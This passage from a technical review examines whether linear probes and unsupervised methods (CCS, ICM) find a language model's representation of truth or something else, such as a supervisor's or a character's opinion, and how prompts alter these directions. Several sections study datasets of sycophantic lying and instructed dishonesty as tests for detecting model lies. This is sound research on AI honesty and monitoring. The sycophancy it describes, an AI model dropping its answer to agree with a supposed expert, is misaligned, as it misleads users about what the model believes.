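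On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 under each of three methods, one of which asked the model directly. Performance fell under all three as the model assigned lower probability to the altered text. The decline was just as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translation lowered performance more than its effect on text probability would predict.

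However, negation barely reduced the performance of a nonlinear probe trained on the negated statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that the negation failures came from the trained probe rather than the underlying representation. This conclusion agrees with the two-direction account.

These results complicate the idea that larger models have a more consistent truth direction. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B passed the negation test on all six topics but was the least robust of the models compared on this measure. The two findings are compatible because the negation test measures whether a direction carries over to negated sentences, while the robustness measure concerns how well any direction works on unusual text. Heavy typos may also make a sentence hard for a model to interpret, in which case there may be little truth information to find. This explanation is less plausible for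 French and Spanish, although machine translation errors could account for some of the drop.

These results limit how well a general truth direction could work on the altered statements, since even a probe fitted to those statements detects truth less well there. They do not show that a model has several truth directions.

### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tries to reconcile these results by proposing that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one. A failed transfer would then mean that the probe had learned a narrow direction, and a successful transfer wouldn't rule out other, narrower directions.

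The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. The researchers added two datasets designed to separate truth from what a listener expects.

The first covers sycophantic lying. It comes from the experiment described earlier, in which the model answered questions again after a supposed expert named a preferred answer. In each lying example, the model dropped its first answer for the expert's. In the matching honest example, the expert preferred the model's first answer, and the model kept it. Because the model agrees with the expert in both, a probe can't separate them just by detecting agreement.

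The second dataset, expectation-inverted lying, consists of the statements that follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, described earlier. The researchers count the *true* statements as lies, because those statements go against what the user expects. A probe that follows literal truth should therefore have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that follows expectation should have one near 1.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both lying datasets, close to guessing. For the expectation-inverted statements, that score fits neither literal truth nor expectation. A probe trained on expectation-inverted statements had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary ones, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. Perhaps it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

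The weighted cosine from the previous section predicted these successes and failures much better than plain cosine did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.56). In simulated data, the weighted version stayed above 0.95, while plain cosine fell as low as 0.01. The researchers suggest that the modest correlation Azizian and colleagues found between angle and transfer reflects a poor choice of angle.

A jointly trained probe worked on every dataset, including both kinds of lying, so a single linear direction can work for all of them. The researchers looked for narrower directions by repeatedly training a joint probe, removing its direction from the hidden states and training another. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and all worked in every domain. After removing these and others that several domains shared, the researchers could still train accurate probes for single domains,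 and most of those probes were near chance in the other domains.

They also used LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, to remove one kind of truth at a time. Probes retrained on the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own data but now transferred to only some domains. A simple model of this pattern assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

Five perpendicular directions may represent different concepts rather than five versions of truth. In the two-number example from the first section, logistic regression found the direction (50, 6). Removing it still leaves the class averages about 5.7 apart, nearly all of it in the number that encodes the supervisor's opinion. A second probe would therefore separate the labels very well while tracking a different concept. Repeated removal can show how many directions predict a label, but a researcher needs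 conflict cases to learn what each one represents.

### Effects of post-training

The same work compares chat models with the base models they were built from. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all except ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama-8B, the AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.59, and the angles between directions also widened.

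So post-training seems to move sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods in these models. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test this by changing the geometry and checking whether sycophancy changed too. The effect is also less stable than it looks from the Llama results, because in two Qwen models it appeared only with much stronger regularization. It therefore depends partly on how the researcher fits the probe.

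The word "lying" may also be inaccurate, because the dataset treats the model's first answer as what it believes. A model that switches after hearing from an expert may have changed its belief, particularly as Llama-70B switched more often when it was unsure or wrong. The researchers repeated the transfer test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly and got much the same result, which makes a change of belief less likely but doesn't rule it out.

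### A shared concept or a blend

A direction that appears only after joint training could be a concept the model uses, or a sum of separate features assembled by the probe, like the (1, 1) direction for geography and arithmetic in the previous section. The probe would perform differently in these two cases on topics left out of training. Suppose a model has separate truth features for geography, arithmetic and chemistry. A probe trained jointly on the first two would have the direction (1, 1, 0), which would not separate true chemistry statements from false ones. A single shared feature would work for chemistry too.

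By this test, simple factual statements seem to share a feature. Marks and Tegmark's number-comparison probes were trained without any Spanish words, so they can't have combined a feature for numbers with one for translation. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues found also carried over to new topics. The results for the seven question-answering tasks look more like a blend of separate directions. When Azizian and colleagues left one dataset out of training, performance on it dropped substantially, and a probe trained on all seven did about as well as the sum of the seven separate directions.

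A probe trained jointly on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying may also blend several features, partly because of how the data are labeled. The probe has to score true statements above false ones in ordinary use, and false ones above true ones after the instruction to be dishonest, so it can't be tracking literal truth alone. It also can't be tracking whether the user gets what they expect, because both kinds of answer in the sycophancy data agree with the user. A large model could plausibly represent a broader notion of honesty in context that might cover every case, but a weighted sum of several narrower features would fit the same labels.

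Steering gives some evidence about which directions the model uses. The spectrum researchers added directions to Llama-8B's hidden states as it processed 1,024 factual questions, then compared the log probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07 because it made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong answer's log probability more. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the general direction is a blend of several directions, which a probe can read even if only the separate parts affect what the model does.

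The effects are small. If the logarithms are natural, a change of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and a change of −0.07 makes it about 7% less likely. The comparison also favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements much like the test questions, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

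Levinstein and Herrmann explain why reading a direction isn't enough to call it a model's belief. Suppose someone has an uncle whose share tips are always wrong, and makes good forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or act on them when he buys shares. Similarly, a joint probe could produce accurate answers from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't believe or act on. To test this, a researcher could apply the joint direction to cases of sycophantic lying and see whether the model returns to its first answer while its answers about what the expert thinks stay the same.

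## Methods without labels, which find the most prominent concept

A probe trained on a supervisor's labels can learn to predict the supervisor's judgments, including the mistaken ones. A method without labels avoids this problem, but it needs another way to distinguish truth from everything else in a hidden state.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed searching a language model for a feature that follows a rule of logic. The rule is that either a clear-cut statement or its negation is true, but not both. They expected few features other than truth to follow this rule, so the search might find truth.

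### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from yes-or-no questions that aren't labeled with the correct answers. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", runs both through the model, and keeps a hidden state for each.

The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one follows "Yes" and the other follows "No". To remove this difference, the researcher normalises the hidden states by subtracting the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No". The difference between true and false statements remains if the right answers are a mixture of yes and no, because each group then contains both kinds of statement. If every right answer were yes, all the "Yes" statements would be true and all the "No" statements false, so the subtraction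 should remove both differences.

The researcher then trains a linear probe that turns each normalised hidden state into a probability $p$ that the statement is true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $x^+$ is the "Yes" statement and $x^-$ is the "No" statement. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless.

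Suppose a truth probe gives 0.98 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.02 to "Are cats mammals? No". Its loss is

$$[0.98 - (1 - 0.02)]^2 + \min\{0.98,\, 0.02\}^2 = 0 + 0.0004$$

A probe that gave 0.5 to both would have a loss of 0.25, and one that gave 0.98 to both would have a loss of about 1.88.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true", since readings of 0.02 and 0.98 give the same loss as 0.98 and 0.02. Burns and colleagues chose whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. So their evaluation used a little label information, and CCS could never score below 50%.

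CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that balanced the two possible answers, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues tried to separate what a model represents from what it outputs by putting a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each test question. In one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the other models weren't misled. Correctly answered questions also had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop. The wrongly answered questions also lowered the accuracy of CCS, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it was applied to hidden states from the part of UnifiedQA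 that writes the answer.

### Other concepts with the same loss

Now suppose that the prompt mentions a character, Alice, and that the model represents her opinion on every question. Alice thinks that cats are not mammals. A probe for her opinion would give 0.02 to the "Yes" statement and 0.98 to the "No" statement:

$$[0.02 - (1 - 0.98)]^2 + \min\{0.02,\, 0.98\}^2 = 0 + 0.0004$$

That is the truth probe's loss. It measures only consistency and confidence, and Alice's opinions about cats are consistent even though they are wrong.

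Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a much more general result. Take any feature $h$ that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that gives $h$ to the "Yes" statement and $1-h$ to the "No" statement has a loss of

$$[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

No probe can do better than zero, so the loss can't rank truth above any other such feature.

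They also proved that any probe can be converted into one that gives any desired set of answers, with the same loss. The conversion replaces both probabilities with one minus their value wherever the desired answer differs from the probe's current one. The proof requires a small correction to the loss function, because the original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. For 0.9 and 0.3 that term is 0.09, but after the conversion to 0.1 and 0.7 it is 0.01. The corrected term squares the smallest distance between either probability and 0 or 1, which gives 0.01 in both cases.

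Both theorems are about which probes could exist, but a linear probe can only read what the hidden states encode linearly, and they probably don't encode whether the number of letters is even. To achieve a low loss, a feature also has to reverse between the "Yes" and "No" statements of a pair. A probe reading a feature with the same value in both would give them the same probability, and the original loss then can't go below 0.2 (reached at $p = 0.4$).

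"Is true" reverses in this way, but so do "agrees with Alice", "agrees with the supervisor" and "is what most people would say". The loss therefore rules out many features, but not the alternatives to truth that matter most here.

### Why prominence matters

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if several features fit the loss equally well, the probe usually finds the one that is most prominent in the hidden states.

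The two-number hidden states from earlier sections show how this works. The first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 3 for statements that Alice accepts and −3 for those she rejects. If Alice's opinions are random, they match the truth half the time, so subtracting the "No" hidden state from the "Yes" hidden state gives (2, 6), (2, −6), (−2, 6) and (−2, −6) equally often.

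Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. The variance is 4 along the truth number and 36 along the opinion number, so PCA finds the opinion direction. A classifier that splits the pairs along this direction matches Alice's opinion every time and the truth only half the time. If the truth number were 4 or −4, PCA would find the truth direction. This is the simplest form of salience, in which a feature that moves the hidden state further is easier to find.

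Variance doesn't appear in the CCS loss, but a feature's prominence still affects which one training finds. A probe of length 1 along the opinion number gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.002. A probe of the same length along the truth number gives 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.07. A longer probe could bring either loss close to zero, so training can end up at either feature, but the loss falls faster along the more prominent one as the probe gets longer.

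Burns and colleagues found that a PCA version of their method did nearly as well as CCS (70.1% against 71.2%), and took this as a sign that truth is prominent in language models. That seems right for their datasets, but PCA doesn't use the consistency rule, so its success also suggests that the rule contributes little. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Such agreement would be good evidence that the two methods find the same concept, but not that the concept is truth.

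### Random words and Alice's opinions

To test what methods without labels find when another concept is more prominent than truth, Farquhar and colleagues added such concepts to ordinary datasets. Most of their main results come from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one task, each contrast pair contained the same film review twice, followed once by a claim that its sentiment was positive and once by a claim that it was negative. With ordinary prompts, the methods classified the reviews well.

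The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of both statements in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the other half. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. PCA and k-means clustering now mostly sorted the pairs by the added word. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values. Since the added word was the same for both statements in a pair, the probes must have detected some combination of the word and the sentiment label.

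The result depended on the data. On a topic-classification task, PCA and k-means still found the right answer, which remained more prominent than the added word.

A more realistic version introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen verdict on each review. The methods without labels predicted Alice's verdict and did badly on the actual sentiment. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the information about the reviews was still there. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the probes predicted Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times.

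Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might only detect whether the word in Alice's verdict ("positive" or "negative") matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than track her opinion.

Another experiment avoids that problem by leaving out Alice's verdict. In the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. On those texts, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the right answer, as did the methods when applied to T5-FLAN-XXL. There is therefore some evidence that these methods can track an implied belief, but it is weaker than the evidence that they track something written in the prompt.

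Even ordinary choices of prompt wording made a difference. On the misconception questions of TruthfulQA, probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret every question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter to a method that detects truth. But Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS works only if the model is actively assessing whether a statement is true, and an instruction might affect whether it does so.

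### Labels chosen for coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples, then fine-tuned it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

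The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model assigns to each label $y_i$ given all the other labelled examples. The term $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time, because trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. It keeps any change that raises the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor early choices. Starting from eight labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately.

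ICM performed much better than CCS. The table gives accuracy for models fine-tuned on supplied labels, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels, and CCS probes.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (Llama 3.1 8B) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA (Llama 3.1 70B) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Llama 3.1 70B) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

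The supplied labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and crowd workers' judgments for the last. ICM also reached about 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, although it did worse on maths and code.

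TruthfulQA is the most informative of these tasks for telling truth from opinion, because labels that followed popular belief would get many of its questions wrong. ICM's accuracy of 90.9% suggests that its labels followed something much closer to truth. However, TruthfulQA is public, and the researchers couldn't check whether it was in Llama's training data.

They also added random errors to a set of correct labels until it was only as accurate as ICM's. Models did substantially better when shown ICM's labels as examples than when shown the corrupted set. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern, and it has found a concept close but not identical to the one in the answer key.

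Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the problem that Farquhar and colleagues raised. It probably helps exclude arbitrary features, but a model given enough of Alice's opinions can predict the rest, so her opinions could also form a coherent set of labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that ICM and several related methods all maximise, at least approximately, the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of behaviours. A model trained on human writing may assign a fairly high probability to a widespread opinion.

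Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the sun mattered and the model didn't associate it with good poetry. They conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model.

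### Professors, punctuation and politics

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods, using more realistic examples of concepts that a method might find instead of truth. The methods included CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels again. Earlier work had found that this gives labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. The paper also tested probes trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that they would also work on harder tasks.

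In the main test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, followed by the claim that the first was more correct than the second. They then added a feature that favoured one solution, chosen at random. In one version, the user said they were unsure but that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the solutions. In the others, one solution had extra punctuation or was in a different tense.

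The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and tense by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense.

That is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately, so the main evidence for the explanation is the size of the drop it is meant to explain. Another possibility is that the professor's answer changed the model's view of the truth, since a professor's answer is normally good evidence about a maths problem and punctuation isn't. Even a method that tracked the model's view perfectly would then lose accuracy. A prompt saying that the professor had picked an answer at random could help separate the two explanations.

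The political test, which has no professor, used statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions.

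So the methods found a different concept from the one named in the prompt. This may be partly because an 8-billion-parameter model often doesn't know whether a politician's claim is true, in which case there is little truth information to find.

Online comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation here, because a model of this size should usually be able to recognise sexually explicit language.

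One proposed remedy changes the normalisation step. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that ordinary normalisation removes the most salient difference within a pair, between "Yes" and "No", but that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. The method therefore groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately. If all the "Banana" pairs fell into one group and all the "Shed" pairs into another, this would remove the average difference between them, and a probe could no longer use it. The method works only if the groups reflect the unwanted feature. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with a professor, it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA.

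They didn't test fine-tuning, so their results bear on ICM only indirectly, through bootstrapped prompting.

### Whether truth-like features are few enough to list

A method that finds the wrong feature might still be useful if there are only a few candidates. Burns (2022) made this argument in a post published alongside the original work on CCS, about how CCS could fit into a wider plan for aligning AI systems. Burns accepts that CCS could find what a human would say instead of what the model believes, and guesses that the language models of the time represented only what a human would say. A much more capable model might represent both.

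The proposal is to run CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found, until the list of truth-like features is complete. Burns expected two to eight candidates and thought even about a thousand would be manageable. It would be useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but not to constantly compute whether Bill Gates would agree.

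Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. All of those beliefs could also be consistent under negation.

There could also be many candidates even if the model represents no one else's beliefs. Suppose it encodes truth about 20 subjects along 20 separate directions. A probe could read each direction either way round, for example classifying true statements about geography as true and true statements about chemistry as false. That gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, different probes, all equally consistent and confident. One labelled example from each subject would exclude nearly all of them. But the labels wouldn't exclude a probe that tracks the supervisor's opinion, because the supervisor supplies them.

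Burns separately suggests a test for that case that needs no labels. On a question that no person can answer, a feature for what people would say should be close to 50/50, while a feature for what the model believes could be confidently yes or no. The researcher could therefore identify the human simulator by its uncertainty. The researcher can choose questions that people know they can't answer, since people are often confident when they are wrong.

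In principle, the CCS loss alone could favor a probe for truth over a probe for human opinion. Suppose people can't answer 100 out of 1,000 questions. A human-opinion probe that gave 0.5 on those 100 and 0.98 or 0.02 on the rest would have an average loss of about 0.025, while a truth probe that gave 0.98 or 0.02 on every question would have an average loss of 0.0004.

A probe's confidence may not match that of the feature it reads, because training can multiply all the scores by the same amount before the probe turns them into probabilities. If a feature for human opinion gives scores of 0.1 and −0.1 on an unanswerable question, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. Multiplying the scores by 40 changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02. The confidence term rewards this change even though the feature is almost neutral on the question.

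Canavan and colleagues found overconfidence of roughly this kind. Using Llama 3.1 70B, they mixed maths problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, the scores would be spread widely for maths and lie close together in the middle for politics. They measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the maths problems. This share would be near 100% in the ideal case and 50% if the two sets of scores had the same distribution. It stayed below 60% for every method that didn't use labels from the test material, even though some of these methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

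These political claims aren't quite the kind Burns has in mind, since many people have firm opinions about guns. The mixture was also artificial, and some methods just separated maths from politics. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a probe's output to show a human simulator's uncertainty.

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ways of making the methods more robust. One was to combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, in the hope that at least one would track truth. In one version, they reversed any probe that disagreed with the majority. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. The other way was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on labels for the easy ones. Both sometimes helped, and the PCA ensembles did not follow political leaning on the fact-checked statements, but no version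 was reliable across the tests.

Labels for easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, can rule out a feature like political leaning, which doesn't predict the answers. But they can't separate truth from the supervisor's opinion, because the supervisor gets these questions right.

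## Prompts and whether they change what is represented

Every elicitation method gives the model some text to read, and rewording that text could have three different effects. It could add noise to the answer, so that the model represents a statement as before but picks another option because the layout changed. It could change how well the model works out the concept, for instance by making a sentence harder to follow. Or it could replace the intended concept with another, such as whether people would agree with the statement. Researchers usually assume that rewording leaves the concept unchanged.

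The pattern of changed answers can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model answers all thousand statements from earlier correctly, including the 50 conflict cases, until a new prompt changes 50 answers. If the cause is random noise, only two or three of the changes should fall on conflict cases, and a majority vote over many wordings should restore the original answers. If the model has become worse at working out what is true, the changes should fall mostly on hard statements, including some that the supervisor gets right. If the model has switched to the supervisor's opinion, all 50 changes should fall on the conflict cases.

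Hidden states provide another check. If the noise affects only the answer, a probe trained under the old prompt should still work under the new one. If the model works out truth less well, even a probe trained on the new hidden states should do worse. A switch of concept is harder to recognise, because a model can keep representing truth while its answers follow something else. The new prompt might also change which direction represents truth. The old probe would then fail and a new one would succeed, but this would also happen if the new probe had found a different concept. Distinguishing these possibilities requires conflict cases, where truth and the other concept give different answers.

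### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Early studies made prompted answers look very noisy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested 53 tasks in ten random layouts each, changing features such as capital letters, spacing, colons and option numbering but not the wording. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the problem. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, changing the layout put it at least two points behind about 14% of the time.

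Most of these results came from comparing the probabilities a model gave to a fixed list of answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that this scoring exaggerates the effect of the prompt. They tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates. Under probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote out its answers and a second language model judged whether they matched the answer key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

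So scoring probably accounts for much of the early sensitivity, although writing an answer is also a different task from ranking a list of options. A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions. Human judges checked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Their verdict was the same every time for 86% of questions on ARC-Challenge, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. Hua and colleagues take the human judgments as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But correctness changed at least once on almost half of the hard questions, which matters when asking which concept a method tracks. Either guessing or reasoning that depends on the prompt would produce this pattern.

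Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that their scoring program missed answers given in the middle of a sentence because it checked for the correct letter only at the start of the output or of its last line. When prompted to reason step by step, five small models averaged 14% on ARC-Challenge with this program and 76% with a better search of the same outputs.

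Some of the sensitivity remained, however. Karmakar and Chatterjee also moved the instruction away from the text it applied to, and all five models then scored between 6 and 47 points lower when classifying short news items by topic or film-review sentences by sentiment. The same change made little difference on exam questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may treat a short sentence without an instruction beside it as text to continue, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the model has missed the task, and the drop doesn't show whether it represents the sentiment differently.

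Models answer opinion questions less consistently than factual ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a question's variants produced the most common answer. For paraphrases, the share was 0.94 on factual questions and 0.89 on opinion questions. For reordered options, it was 0.49 and 0.33. The paper does not make clear whether reordered opinion options were matched by content or by letter, and matching by letter would make a model with a steady opinion look inconsistent. The small gap for paraphrases is easier to interpret. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a model may treat small changes in an opinion question as hints about how to respond. If so, these changes would do more than add noise, because the answer would depend partly on what the model infers the questioner wants.

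### Reading a statement and being asked about it

A model's answers alone aren't enough to tell whether a prompt changes the underlying representation, so Poulis and colleagues compared hidden states. Their statements included simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France"), negations, pairs of facts joined by "and", counting tasks (such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany), and sums with one, two or three operations. They gave the model each statement either alone or with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it, and trained a logistic-regression probe on the last token at every layer. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

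Probes could find truth whether or not the prompt asked about it, but along different directions. For simple facts, negations and joined facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. For sums and counting, they were dissimilar in early and middle layers and more alike in the last ones. The wording of the question mattered much less. Probes found much the same direction whether the prompt asked if a statement was correct, if it was true or false, or if the model was able to evaluate its truthfulness.

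The probes trained on bare statements transferred unevenly to the question prompts. On simple facts and their negations, performance fell sharply at some layers but changed little at others. On the counting tasks, the gap was large throughout. Performance on sums fell somewhat but never collapsed.

Asking a question also changed which tasks shared a direction. Without a question, a layer-25 probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined facts, while a probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly. With a question, the averages were 1.0 and 0.96 respectively. Perhaps a question leads the model to evaluate sums and facts more similarly. The effect varied by model family. In the Gemma models, a question mainly improved transfer from counting to simpler facts.

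For some tasks, including a question in the prompt meant that a probe could detect truth only at a later layer, or lowered the best score that a probe reached on the task it was trained on. Better transfer therefore didn't mean that the model computed truth better in general.

Comparisons between prompts also depend heavily on the layer. Probes could detect the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, but could detect the truth of sums and longer counts only in much later ones. A high score in an early layer can also be misleading. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on simple facts did almost perfectly on new ones but ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ from the earlier account of negation explains this, since it accounted for more of the truth-related variation than the general direction $t_G$ at layer 7, about the same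 amount at layer 12, and less by layer 16. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in the computation, not a fixed property of truth in these models.

No prompt made probes trained on easy statements work well on harder ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Performance dropped once a list had three cities, probably because the model could no longer rely on checking whether both cities were in the country. The harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the drop.

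### The effect of the answer cue

The bare statements end with a full stop and the question prompts with a colon, so the probes were applied to different tokens. Poulis and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt separately to check whether this difference explained the result.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low, and near zero for simple facts |
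| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | About the same as with a colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | None | High |
| Unrelated words, or an instruction to read the sentence | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question |

The prompt had its full effect only when it included both a question and a cue to answer it. Putting the question before the statement hardly changed the direction if the word "Answer" was missing. An answer cue after unrelated words changed the direction partway, but transfer between tasks stayed about the same as for bare statements. The final punctuation made almost no difference.

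This suggests that the question probes may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. When the prompt asks whether a statement is correct, the right answer is "yes" for every true statement and "no" for every false one, so truth can't be distinguished from the planned answer. Prompts asking for "TRUE" or "FALSE" gave a similar direction, so it isn't tied to one word, but it could represent agreement more generally. The prompt asking whether the model is *able* to evaluate a statement provides a little evidence against this explanation, because its literal answer is always "yes", yet its direction lined up with the others. However, the model may have treated that prompt as a request to judge the statement.

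Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would separate the two concepts, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "no". Instructing the model to answer falsely could also separate them. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers, and their models had at most 9 billion parameters. Their results therefore show that the direction changes with the prompt, but not whether the concept does.

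### What a prompt does to the hidden states

The simplest change a prompt could make is to add the same vector $b$ to every hidden state. That can't change a truth direction computed as a mean difference, because the vector cancels:

$$(\bar h_{\text{true}} + b) - (\bar h_{\text{false}} + b) = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

A constant shift can still make a probe with a fixed cut-off misclassify statements. Suppose true statements score 5, false ones score −5, and the cut-off is zero. If the new prompt adds 8 to every score, they become 13 and 3, and the probe classifies every statement as true. True statements still score higher than false ones, so the AUROC stays at 1. Poulis and colleagues found drops in AUROC, so something other than a constant shift must have caused them.

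Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how much of a prompt's effect is a constant shift. They showed models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". They then looked for a single formula that would convert the hidden states from one prompt into those from the other. They started with a constant shift and then allowed rotation with uniform scaling, separate scaling of each rotated dimension, and finally an affine map, which can also mix dimensions:

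$$f(x) = b + (x - a)M$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fixed vectors and $M$ is a matrix. An affine map turns a mean difference $d$ into $dM$, which can point in a completely different direction. They also tried a small neural network, which can make nonlinear changes.

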